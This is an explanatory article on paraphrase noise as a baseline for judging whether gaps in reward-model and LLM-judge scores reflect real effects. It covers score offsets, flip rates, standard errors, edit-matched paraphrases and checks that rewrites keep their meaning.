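# Paraphrase noise as a baseline for judging whether reward differences are real

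## Reward scores and the question of whether a difference is real

Wording noise, also called paraphrase noise, is how much a score changes when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. The scores come from two kinds of automatic grader for the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A reward model is trained to give a response to a prompt a numerical score for quality. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to rate a response or choose the better of two.

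Researchers and companies draw important conclusions from gaps between such scores, for example that one chatbot is better than another or that a grader is biased against some group. But both kinds of grader also give different scores to texts that mean the same thing, so the wording alone may have produced the gap. One way to check is to reword texts without changing their meaning and compare the resulting changes in score with the gap.

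### What a reward model's number means

Developers usually train a reward model on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and a person or an automatic check has marked one response as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, describe it, the standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is then

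$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). Nobody gives the model a target score for any single response. (There are exceptions. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, also describe reward models that learn by regression from responses with scores attached, and those take over whatever scale the scores had.)

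The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged. The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short proof that replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + f(x), for any function f of the prompt, has no effect on the probability, because the factor e^f(x) appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. One reward model could therefore score two answers at 5 and 4, another could score them at −20 and −21, and both would fit the preference data equally well. The gap of 1 is meaningful for answers to the same prompt, but the data don't determine how a 5 on one prompt compares with a 5 on another.

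Developers have ways of dealing with the arbitrary offset in reward scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes shifting all scores by one constant for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model from OpenAI, so that answers written by human labelers averaged zero. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on large scores during training, which pulls the offset towards zero under every prompt but doesn't fix it there. Both methods give the scores an origin by convention rather than recovering one from the preference data.

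The formula converts the gap between two scores on the same prompt into a probability. A gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. These percentages hold only if the model's margins match how often it is right, and Fan and colleagues warn that training on weak labels can inflate the margins. *WildReward* (2026) fitted two extra parameters on half of its test data before treating score margins as confidence. Reward models also differ from one another in both scale and offset, so *DARC* (2026), which combines several of them, first rescales each model's scores within each prompt by their mean and spread.

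A reward gap of 0.3 therefore means little without a scale to compare it to. One candidate is the usual spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. Another is how much scores change under rewording that should not affect them.

### LLM judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formats still in use for LLM judges. A judge either grades a single answer or compares two answers to the same question, picking the better one or declaring a tie. In either format, the prompt may include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Unlike most reward models, a judge works from written instructions, and the same instruction can be worded in different ways. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) pairs instructions that ask for the same verdict on the same text, such as "Is this statement factually correct?"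 and "Is the following statement accurate?"

Choices between two answers are usually summarized as a win rate. In AlpacaEval, for example, a widely used test of instruction following, the win rate is the fraction of times a strong language model prefers the tested model's outputs to those of a fixed reference model (*RainbowPO*, 2024). A win rate of 50% means the two models tied, so win rates have a natural point of no difference, which raw reward scores lack. But each win rate still applies to only one judge, one instruction and one opponent.

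LLM judges' ratings are coarser than they look. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, separate ratings tied 59.8% of the time. When the same judge compared both answers together, ties fell to 3.9% and its agreement with the reference labels rose. Equal ratings are therefore poor evidence of equal quality. Landesberg also found that 74% of the variation in ratings was between prompts and only 26% was between answers to the same prompt, so a difference in average ratings on two different sets of prompts largely reflects the prompts. Reward models have much the same practical problem, but in their case the cause is that preference training leaves the prompt offset undetermined.

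### A polite answer, reworded

Suppose a customer asks a shop, "I bought this kettle six weeks ago. Can I return it?" A reward model scores three possible answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Blunt: "No. Returns close after 30 days." | 1.2 |
| Polite: "I'm sorry, but we can only accept returns within 30 days." | 1.5 |
| Polite, reworded: "Apologies, our return window is 30 days, so we can't take it back." | 1.1 |

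Someone who compared only the first two answers would conclude that the model rewards politeness by 0.3, but with the third answer in place of the second, they would conclude that it penalises politeness by 0.1. The two polite answers tell the customer the same thing in about the same tone, yet their scores differ by 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 difference attributed to politeness.

Politeness may still affect the score. The two polite wordings average 1.3, slightly above the blunt answer, and nobody has scored rewordings of the blunt answer. Three scores are too few to tell. We need to compare the 0.3 difference with a paraphrase baseline, the distribution of score changes that meaning-preserving rewrites cause.

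Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Compared to What?*, using a model that answers questions rather than one that grades them. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer on 14.9% of the questions (roughly 137), while paraphrasing one sentence per question and keeping the gender the same changed it on 14.1% (roughly 130). The 14.9% would look like a serious gender effect on its own, but given the paraphrase result, it is not evidence that gender matters. Gender may still matter on some of the questions, since two similar totals can have different causes.

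### What else moves a score, and how to count it

Wording is one source of variation among several.

- A judge that samples its output can return a different verdict on exactly the same input, which is rerun noise; a reward model that computes its score in a single pass has little of it.
- Wording noise can enter through the prompt, the response or, with a judge, the instructions.
- The order in which a judge sees two answers can change which one it picks, and layout (spacing, lists, the way a final answer is set off) can move scores as well.
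- The prompts in a test are a sample, and another equally good sample would give another average.
- Graders differ among themselves: Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more, though they thought their data too thin to call this self-preference.

The flip rate is the share of items on which a verdict changes between two versions of the input. The 14.9% and 14.1% above are flip rates. The measure is easy to understand but rather coarse. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", so the change doesn't affect the flip rate.

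Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs in which a reward model scores the better response higher. It uses only the order of two scores under one prompt, so it doesn't matter that the scores lack a fixed scale. Changes that affect both responses equally shouldn't matter either, which is why Wu and colleagues rely on it. A model might reasonably lower a response's score for the style of added quotation marks, but if both responses have them, the better one should still score higher. Random guessing gets 50% on pairs. *REWARDBENCH 2* uses a similar accuracy measure but mostly asks for the one correct response among four, where random guessing gets 25%.

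For scores that are plain numbers, the standard deviation says how widely they scatter around their mean (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it). The standard error says how far the mean itself would typically stray if one drew a new sample of the same size. With N independent items,

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B answers 52. If each question drawn has an even chance of being one that A answers correctly, A's total has a standard deviation of 5 questions from the random choice of questions alone. A lead of 2 is not unusual, even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question.

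Suppose the kettle example had 100 customer questions instead of one. The polite answer beats the blunt one by 0.3 on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is then 0.1, so the average gap is three standard errors from zero, which most researchers would accept as real. But the standard error only measures the uncertainty from sampling the questions. If every polite answer opens with "I'm sorry, but" and the reward model gives that phrase a higher score, this would raise all 100 gaps together, and the standard error would not reflect it.

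### Decisions that rest on small gaps

People most often compare scores to choose a model. The two best systems in the *REWARDBENCH 2* results averaged 77.2 and 76.7 points. If each of the 1,865 items counts as simply right or wrong, the leader's average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, given the sizes of the benchmark's six domains. Wang found that on many language-model benchmarks the standard error of a difference between two models is about as large as that of one model alone. By that rule of thumb, the half-point lead is less than half a standard error, even without counting any variation from rewording the prompts.

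Choosing a single answer can be harder still. In "best-of-n" selection, a system writes several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the score differences between answers to the same prompt matter. Landesberg tested this with four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but picking by those ratings captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect picking would have brought over choosing at random.

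Safety assessments also use judge scores. In Petri, a set of alignment tests from Anthropic, one model simulates scenarios and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models for dialect bias by giving them the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, each time with the same correct answer, and subtracting the second score from the first. The average gap was +0.43 on algorithm problems and −0.14 on planning problems, both statistically significant. However, no task's gap exceeded 0.25 standard deviations, so the 0.43 is a smaller effect than it looks. It seems a more serious problem that the subtraction compares scores across two different prompts. Bradley-Terry training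 leaves each prompt's score offset free, so some or all of the gap could come from a difference in offsets.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, met the same problem with prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. They scored both answers under one prompt. For example, they took the answer written for the man, changed the gendered words, and scored it under the woman's prompt, as they did the answer written for her. Any shift caused by the prompt itself then affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. GRPO, a common method for training a language model against a reward model, standardises scores among the responses to each prompt, so a shift that is equal for all of them has no effect. It would matter to anyone who ranks answers to different prompts by raw score.

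The last kind of decision is whether an intervention helped. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, compares several ways of training chatbots on preference data. The paper uses one version of AlpacaEval to choose training settings and the next version to measure the quality of the outcome, so both stages depend on a judge's verdicts. For one of the models, it reports "a small decrease" in instruction following under one of the new methods, alongside better benchmark results. To decide whether such a drop is worth acting on, one would want to know how much the win rate changes when the training stays the same and only the judge's instructions are reworded.

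## Stating the claim and choosing the baseline that fits it

Checking a score difference against rewording requires choosing which text to reword, and the right choice depends on what the difference is supposed to show. With an LLM judge, the options include the prompt, the response and the judge's instruction. The effect of rewording one reveals little about the effect of rewording the others.

### Why a change of attribute is also a change of wording

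Yang and colleagues offer a general argument for a paraphrase baseline. A language model receives only text, so a researcher who wants to know how a patient's gender affects an answer can only change words. There are several ways to do this, such as swapping the pronouns or editing a line that reads "patient gender: male". The argument's other premise is empirical and holds that models respond to wording even when the meaning stays the same. If so, the change in output after a gender swap combines the effect of gender with the effect of the particular words that express it. To show that gender matters, the researcher also needs to know how much the output changes when only the wording does.

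The first premise is hard to dispute. The second could be false for a particular grader, but then paraphrasing would barely change the grader's scores, the baseline would be close to zero, and the check would have wasted only some computing time.

The step from this argument to the baseline itself is the weakest. A paraphrase shows how a typical rewording changes a score, which may differ from how the words of the target edit changed it. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers containing "I'm sorry, but", as in the kettle example, a politeness edit that adds the phrase to every answer may well exceed the baseline, because ordinary paraphrases won't contain it. The effect of one phrase would then be mistaken for an effect of politeness. This is a shared wording shift, an effect of wording that moves the comparison the same way on every item, however many items there are. Yang and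 colleagues accept this limit, writing that their tests measure an average effect over the particular texts in the experiment and not the effect of the underlying variable.

Their vocabulary comes from causal inference, where medical researchers have long faced the same problem with treatments. Causal analysis normally assumes that each person has a single outcome under each treatment, however they came to receive it. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* notes that epidemiologists sometimes call this "treatment variation irrelevance". *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives breastfeeding as an example of how the assumption can fail. Some mothers who start will continue for three months, others will stop sooner, and some use a bottle. The baby's weight at three months may depend on these details, so "the effect of starting breastfeeding" has no single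 value until someone specifies the version. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) uses the term "compound treatment" for a treatment that can come about in many more specific ways. Politeness in a text is also a compound treatment, because a writer can apologise, thank the customer or soften the refusal, and a reward model may score each differently.

Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the causal-inference literature:

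- Narrow the treatment until its versions no longer differ in ways that matter. "Politeness raises the score" becomes "opening with 'I'm sorry, but' raises the score", which is testable without any paraphrases but much less interesting.
- Vary the version and show that the effect is stable. If apologies and thanks both raise the score by about 0.3, no single phrase is responsible.
- Accept that the versions differ and estimate an average across them. In medicine this could be the average over the versions of a treatment in current use, as in *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020). For text, it is an average over whatever edits the rewriting model produced, and another rewriter could give another average.

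They describe their baseline as a form of the averaging remedy. It is modest because it tests whether the target edit has more effect than a harmless rewording, without estimating how much of the change the attribute caused. But it needs only one extra rewrite per item. Only the second remedy deals directly with shared wording shifts, so for an important claim it seems worth expressing the attribute in several ways as well as running the baseline.

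### Which text to reword

Every claim about a score difference leaves some wording unspecified, and the baseline should vary that wording. For example, someone who says that a judge prefers model A to model B does not usually mean that it does so only when the instruction begins with "You are an impartial judge", so the baseline should include paraphrases of the instruction.

| Claim | Reword | Keep the same | Compare |
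|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model favours responses with some attribute | The responses, without changing the attribute | The prompt | The score change from the target edit with the score changes from rewording |
| A judge prefers model A's answers to model B's | The judge's instruction | Both sets of answers | The win rate under each instruction |
| Training improved a model | The test prompts and the judge's instruction | The two versions of the model | The before-and-after gap under each wording |
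| One reward model is more accurate than another | The benchmark pairs, without changing which response is better | The two reward models | The gap in ranking accuracy under each wording |

For a target edit, the prompt stays the same because reward scores under different prompts aren't comparable. The claim also needs to specify which responses the edit starts from. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for measuring what reward models respond to, points out that making helpful responses unhelpful can have a substantially different effect from making unhelpful ones helpful. The instruction to the rewriter matters too, because it defines the attribute. Adding "providing additional relevant information" to "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" will produce different edits and therefore define a different attribute.

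When a judge compares two models to test whether one is better, the baseline should reword the judge's instruction and leave the answers unchanged. Phrasing is part of what the models produced and part of what makes an answer good. Rewording the answers would replace both models' styles with the rewriter's, so any remaining gap would be in content. That could be useful for testing the narrower claim that one model's content is better. Suppose model A wins 54% of comparisons under the published instruction, and 49%, 52% and 47% under three rewordings of it. The 54% is then poor evidence that A is better, even if the comparison used many questions.

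A claim that training improved a model can depend on the wording of the test prompts or of the instruction given to the judge that rates the responses. Rewording the test prompts requires new responses from the model both before and after training. This is worth doing because the model may have improved only on phrasings that are common in the training data. The relevant measure is the gap between the two versions' scores. If a new wording lowers both scores by five points, the improvement is as large as before. If a reward model does the scoring, there is no judge's instruction, so only the test prompts can be reworded.

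Two reward models can have different score scales, so the last comparison uses ranking accuracy. The rewriter should reword both responses in a pair, because polishing only the worse one may make the benchmark's label wrong.

### Reruns, added sentences and paraphrases

The easiest baseline is to score the same input again. This measures rerun noise, which a real effect should at least exceed. But reward models usually have so little rerun noise that almost any edit will exceed it. The baseline is also too lenient for models that sample their answers. Yang and colleagues edited the patient's gender or the writing style in medical questions, which gave 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the answers changed more than they did on reruns, but in 12 of those 14 the change was indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from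 the tests, since the two comparisons used different statistics and the one against paraphrases was stricter. Even so, it would be risky to treat any change larger than rerun noise as an effect of the attribute.

Another simple option is to add an irrelevant sentence. Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of each medical question. This leaves the original text intact, so there is little risk of distorting it. But it is only one change, its effect may be specific to that sentence, and it doesn't test sensitivity to the words already there. It also suits prompts better than responses, because an irrelevant opening sentence makes a chatbot's answer slightly worse, and a good reward model should lower the score.

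A free paraphrase rewrites the text with no limit on how much changes. It tests wording directly, but its effect can depend on how much it changes. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of paraphrased tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A gender swap that alters two words would therefore look harmless next to a paraphrase that alters half the text, even if the model did react to gender. Conversely, a large edit can seem to matter for its content only because the baseline changes less text. Edits that made the patient sound uncertain or more expressive typically changed more than half of the tokens. Both stood out against the added sentence, but only the expressive style stood out against a paraphrase of similar size, and only on the smaller of two models.

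Yang and colleagues use an edit-matched paraphrase as their main baseline. It changes about the same share of tokens as the target edit, which avoids both errors, but it doesn't match the kind of change. A pronoun and an adjective each count as one token, yet a model may not be equally sensitive to both. Yang and colleagues call this baseline one choice among several and suggest that future work define a distribution of acceptable small edits. The other three claims in the table have no target edit to match, so the natural baseline for them is a free paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

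A paraphrase that changes the meaning usually makes the baseline too large, which makes real effects harder to detect. This is one reason Yang and colleagues interpret a failure to exceed the baseline as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing" rather than "no effect".

### Three questions about the same scores

With scores for the original texts, the target edits and the paraphrases in hand, there are still three different things to ask:

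1. Did this one score move more than rewording usually moves it?
2. Does the target edit move scores in one direction on average?
3. Does the target edit cause more change, up or down, than a paraphrase does?

The same data can give different answers. Suppose that politeness adds exactly 0.3 to the score of every response, and that wording noise adds a random, bell-shaped amount with a standard deviation of 1.0. A researcher has 400 responses, each with one politeness edit and one paraphrase. (The numbers are invented.)

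A change of 0.3 is common for a single response, since paraphrases move the score by at least that much about three times in four. The score will even fall on about 38% of the responses, although politeness helped every one of them. But the average change has a standard error of 1.0/√400 = 0.05, so we can be quite certain of an average change of 0.3, which is six standard errors from zero, even though individual scores vary far more. If the researcher ignores direction and compares only the sizes of the changes, the average is about 0.83 for the politeness edits and 0.80 for the paraphrases. That difference is smaller than its own standard error, so the researcher would probably report that politeness has no detectable effect.

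Yang and colleagues found a small but consistent shift when they had a model decide from a biography whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, measured on the same scale as a Bradley-Terry reward gap. The log-odds had standard deviations of 15 to 20, so the shift rarely changed the answer. The answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than it did for paraphrases, even though the direction of the shift was clear.

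An edit can also change scores far more than a paraphrase does without shifting the average. If politeness raises scores for answers to complaints and lowers them for answers to technical questions, the average change may be zero. On the medical exam questions, the gender swap and the paraphrase had similar flip rates, but flip rates measure only the amount of change, so this result doesn't rule out a small shift in one direction.

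An average shift still needs a fair comparison, because rewriting can itself push scores in one direction. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews in which they had planted typos. They tested an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. One review, full of typos and starting with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2.0 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives the correct difference of zero.

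This double rewriting works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and have an additive effect on the score. Typo correction meets these conditions fairly well, but the phrase "I'm sorry, but" doesn't, because it appears when the rewriter makes a response polite and disappears when it makes the response blunt. Double rewriting therefore removes the effects of the rewriter's general habits, but not those of wording changes that consistently accompany the attribute.

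### Is a reworded instruction still the same judge?

A serious objection to the advice to reword a judge's instruction is that the two wordings might measure different things. The gap between their results would then not be noise, just as the gap between a student's reading and spelling scores is not simply noise.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of each exam question. In their version, the texts under evaluation replace the students, and variants of the judge's prompt replace the exam questions. They make only minor edits to each prompt: typos in five words, up to three extra line breaks, and synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They write that paraphrasing full sentences or reordering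 the scoring criteria would "effectively constitute a new measurement instrument", which needs its own reliability check.

This is reasonable for some purposes. A company that has checked one prompt against human ratings, and will use only that prompt, mainly needs to know whether a stray line break could change the scores. But Choi and colleagues justify it on the grounds that larger rewordings substantially alter a model's outputs. If a rewording that changes scores a lot counts as a new instrument, no judge could ever show much wording noise, because the definition would exclude the worst cases.

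Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on measuring the reliability of LLM ratings, instead uses meaning to decide whether a changed prompt is a new instrument. A researcher first decides which prompts would be equally acceptable for the purpose. Adding a criterion creates a new instrument, but reordering the descriptions of the score levels, or changing the judge's assigned role or the output format, does not. Kishore therefore treats reordering parts of a rubric as ordinary variation that a good study should include, whereas Choi and colleagues treat it as creating a new instrument.

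Kishore's line seems better, because small edits can also change a prompt's meaning. In a prompt for rating chatbot answers, Choi and colleagues replaced "consistent" with "coherent" as a synonym, but coherence is one of the five qualities the judge has to rate in that task. That swap may have changed the question more than reordering the paragraphs would.

The main reply to the objection is that the claim isn't limited to one prompt. "Model A writes better summaries than model B" doesn't mention a prompt, so readers will expect it to hold under any sensible instruction and would want to know if it held under only one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges two equivalent instructions for ten questions, with 20 runs each, and the majority verdict changed for several questions. It concludes that "the judge" is a model together with a prompt. Even if this is right, the baseline is still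 needed, because a result from one such pair is evidence about only that pair until someone tries others.

The alternative is to claim only that this judge prefers model A when given this instruction. The claim then doesn't have to hold when the instruction is reworded. Kishore describes the same choice for judge models. In an example with simulated ratings, the reliability coefficient (which runs from 0 to 1) is 0.93 if the study's three judges are treated as a sample of all capable judges, and 0.98 if they are the only judges of interest. The higher figure is valid only for the narrower claim, and Kishore asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

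Someone also has to decide which instructions are equivalent. Bellibatlu and colleagues call equivalence a "construct assumption". If two instructions ask for different things, a judge that answers both correctly will look unstable. This happened in an earlier version of their benchmark, since withdrawn, where one template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" and made every judge seem less consistent than it was. For the new version, they leave open whether "factually correct" and "accurate" are synonyms for any given judge. That seems too generous to the judges. If people who know the task read the two phrases as the same request and the judge does not, the difference is the wording noise that the baseline should capture. It makes sense for people to decide which wordings are equivalent before they see any scores, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss an inconvenient wording as having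 asked for something different.

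## Making rewrites that keep the meaning, and checking them

A paraphrase baseline is unreliable if the paraphrases change the meaning or barely change the wording. A paraphraser may also tidy up the text, which raises scores consistently rather than adding noise.

### Ways to reword a text

The simplest way to paraphrase a judge's instruction is to write a few versions by hand. Bellibatlu and colleagues use five fixed templates for each of four tasks and insert the text to be judged into them. The inserted text doesn't affect whether two templates mean the same thing, so a reader can check all 880 items by reading forty pairs of templates. However, the results apply only to those five wordings of each task and might not hold for a sixth.

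Fixed templates are little use for rewording responses, since every response is different. The usual tool is a language model instructed to paraphrase. This is cheap and works on any text, but unless the instruction says what to change, the model's habits determine what changes. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for paraphrases without further guidance. By their rather rough automatic classification, most were more formal versions or synonym swaps. The added formality is a problem for a reward baseline, because a reward model may have learned to score formality, and it would be a serious problem in a study of politeness.

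They therefore also requested specific kinds of rewrite, such as new prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive, or a formal style. Different kinds had different effects. On a test of social bias, Llama-3-8B's accuracy relative to the original wording rose by 1.9% with formal rewrites and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, while the average change over all the kinds was close to zero.

Human annotators accepted only 62% of DeepSeek's synonym substitutions, even though this kind of rewrite leaves the sentence structure alone and makes the size of the edit easy to control. The annotators also barely agreed on which ones to accept. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.16, compared with 0.92 for DeepSeek's preposition changes. About half of the errors were sentences that no longer sounded natural, which a reward model may well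 penalise.

Back-translation translates a text into another language and back. Nobody has to specify which words to change, and translation systems are built to preserve meaning. However, the size of the edit is hard to control, and the tone can be lost. For paraphrasing responses, a language model with explicit limits on what it may change seems the best default.

### Matching the size of the edit

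Yang and colleagues produce their edit-matched paraphrases as follows:

1. Count the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the target edit, and divide by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Ask a language model (they used GPT-5.2) for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the same share of tokens.
3. Measure the paraphrase in the same way, report the result to the model and ask again, until the share is within 0.5 percentage points of the target.
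4. If 50 attempts fail, use the closest one that does not exceed the target.

In a 58-token message, one patient asks about arm pain after sneezing. The gender swap changed one token. GPT-5.2 matched the size of that change on its first attempt by replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

This effort is needed because larger paraphrases change more answers. In the test behind the flip rates mentioned earlier, Llama-3.1-8B answered three yes-or-no triage questions about 100 patient descriptions. The rise from 6% to 14% was on whether the patient could manage at home. On whether the patient needed a visit, the flip rate rose from 5% to 13%. It stayed flat on whether the patient needed resources such as lab tests, but the model had answered yes for 99 of the 100 originals. Each rise is only eight patients, which is enough to justify matching but too small to show much about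 the exact shape of the relationship.

Matching works well for small edits. Where the target edit changed up to 20% of the tokens, 200 of 204 paraphrases were within the tolerance. Above 20%, only 43 of 196 were, and the rest fell short by 27 percentage points on average. Some edits add so much text that they change several times as many tokens as the original contains. An expressive version of the sneezing message took 222 token operations, and GPT-5.2's paraphrases had reached only 142 after 50 attempts.

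The long paraphrase of that message also describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said. A model that has to change a lot of text without changing the meaning will probably start inventing details. If a politeness edit rewrites half of each response, it seems better to make that edit smaller than to require an equally large paraphrase.

### Checking that the meaning survived

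The check that takes the least effort is embedding similarity. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Researchers accept a rewrite if its similarity to the original exceeds a threshold. Chataigner and colleagues used 0.75, and others often use 0.80.

These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a strict one may select paraphrases that change very little, which would make the baseline too small. *Understanding the Effects of Human-written Paraphrases in LLM-generated Text Detection* (2024) reports average similarities just above 0.7 for human-written paraphrases in three datasets. BART, an older paraphrasing model, stayed above 0.9 on two of these datasets even after repeated rounds of rewriting. Its higher scores probably don't reflect a better understanding of the texts, since a rewriter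 can also get a high similarity by changing very little.

High similarity doesn't guarantee stable verdicts either. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each judge prompt. The versions had an average similarity of 0.93 but shared relatively few words. Across pairs of prompts, the correlation between similarity and agreement in the judge's verdicts was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

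Similarity scores can still be useful despite this result. Nearly all of them were between 0.92 and 0.95, which leaves little variation for detecting a correlation. More importantly, a check on meaning isn't supposed to predict stability, and a filter that did would remove the wording noise that the baseline should capture. The result does show that the baseline is still needed when similarity scores are high.

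Human ratings are a better but imperfect check. Subasic and colleagues showed each pair of prompts to three annotators and asked whether both required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100. One of their examples suggests why it wasn't higher. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation could pass the first test and fail the second.

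A more demanding check is to have people do the task under both wordings. Subasic and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered annotator agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. People are therefore also sensitive to wording, so it is unreasonable to expect a judge to show no change.

Raters checking reworded responses should look for small changes in content. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), human raters generally tolerated new word order and substituted words, but strongly penalised unsupported inferences and subtle changes in fact or implied intent. In the kettle example, "we can usually only accept returns within 30 days" would read fluently and get a high similarity score, but "usually" changes the shop's policy.

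Human checking is expensive, so Chataigner and colleagues tried to automate it. They collected human labels for 4,452 paraphrases and tuned filters for similarity, naturalness and whether the rewrite followed the instruction. Among the rewrites that passed the filters, people accepted 93% of the formal ones, 67% of the synonym substitutions and 43% of the switches between active and passive voice. Most of the errors in the active-passive category were failures to follow the instruction. For example, a model might also swap a word while changing the voice, but the result may still be a good paraphrase for a baseline.

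### Errors in the design of a test

Judge instructions have a fixed set of permitted answers, which makes some errors easy to find automatically. The script that Bellibatlu and colleagues use checks four things about their templates:

- Both templates in a pair allow the same answers.
- Each answer means the same thing under both.
- Each template uses the vocabulary of its own task.
- The two are not near-copies.

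The second check would have caught the inverted template in Bellibatlu and colleagues' withdrawn first version, where judges were asked whether a response contained factual errors and had to answer "NO" if it was accurate. An embedding might well miss the inversion, because the topic and much of the vocabulary stay the same. The researchers recognised the defect because the apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge. Judges normally differ in sensitivity, so a near-uniform flip rate in any baseline is a reason to reread the rewrite.

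The script cannot show that two templates call for the same judgement. Bellibatlu and colleagues also had language models check the pairs. The models unanimously judged them equivalent, but the researchers disregard this result because the models had consulted the code that generated the prompts and the equivalence tests, instead of judging the pairs as shown.

The inverted template was only one of several problems. The first version contained 75 items that the authors had written into the code but described as coming from existing benchmarks. In every comparison of two candidates the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. The rebuilt version then had new faults, which the authors found and fixed:

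- They rotated the template pairs in step with the alternation of correct and incorrect statements, so the wording gave away the answer.
- Some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, which affected nearly half of the preference items.
- An attempt to remove an advantage for longer responses left one group of items harder than the other.

Each fault had passed every check in place at the time. The faults were exposed by asking how well a rule with no understanding of the task would score. Anyone who uses several wordings across a set of items can run the same check by assigning the wordings at random and then testing whether the wording alone predicts the correct answer.

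### When the paraphraser improves the text

The most important failure for reward scores is a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but makes the text better or worse, which shifts the average score. Such a paraphrase can pass every check on meaning. For example, a language model asked to paraphrase a response may also fix its typos, shorten it, or give it the even, well-organised style that language models tend to produce.

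In an invented example, a language model rewrites 400 customer-service answers to be more polite, and their average score rises by 0.6. When the same model paraphrases the originals without making them more polite, the average rises by 0.5. Comparing the polite versions with the paraphrases instead of the originals reduces the estimated effect of politeness from 0.6 to about 0.1. The rest of the increase comes from the rewriting itself. Using more answers would not remove this wording shift, because it is shared across answers and does not average out.

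Yang and colleagues found average shifts of this kind when they repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. Paraphrasing the patient descriptions significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, at the 5% level. If the paraphrases had moved the probability up and down at random, one or two of the comparisons would typically have been significant. All 28 reuse the same 50 descriptions, so they count as far fewer than 28 independent findings, but they still contradict the idea that paraphrase effects always average out.

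Rewriting doesn't always move the average. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared a judge's relevance ratings for human-written documents and for versions rewritten by a language model, and found no shift towards higher ratings. The paper limits this finding to the rewriter and judge it tested. Relevance depends mainly on content, so a polished style may affect relevance ratings less than it affects scores from a reward model that rates general quality.

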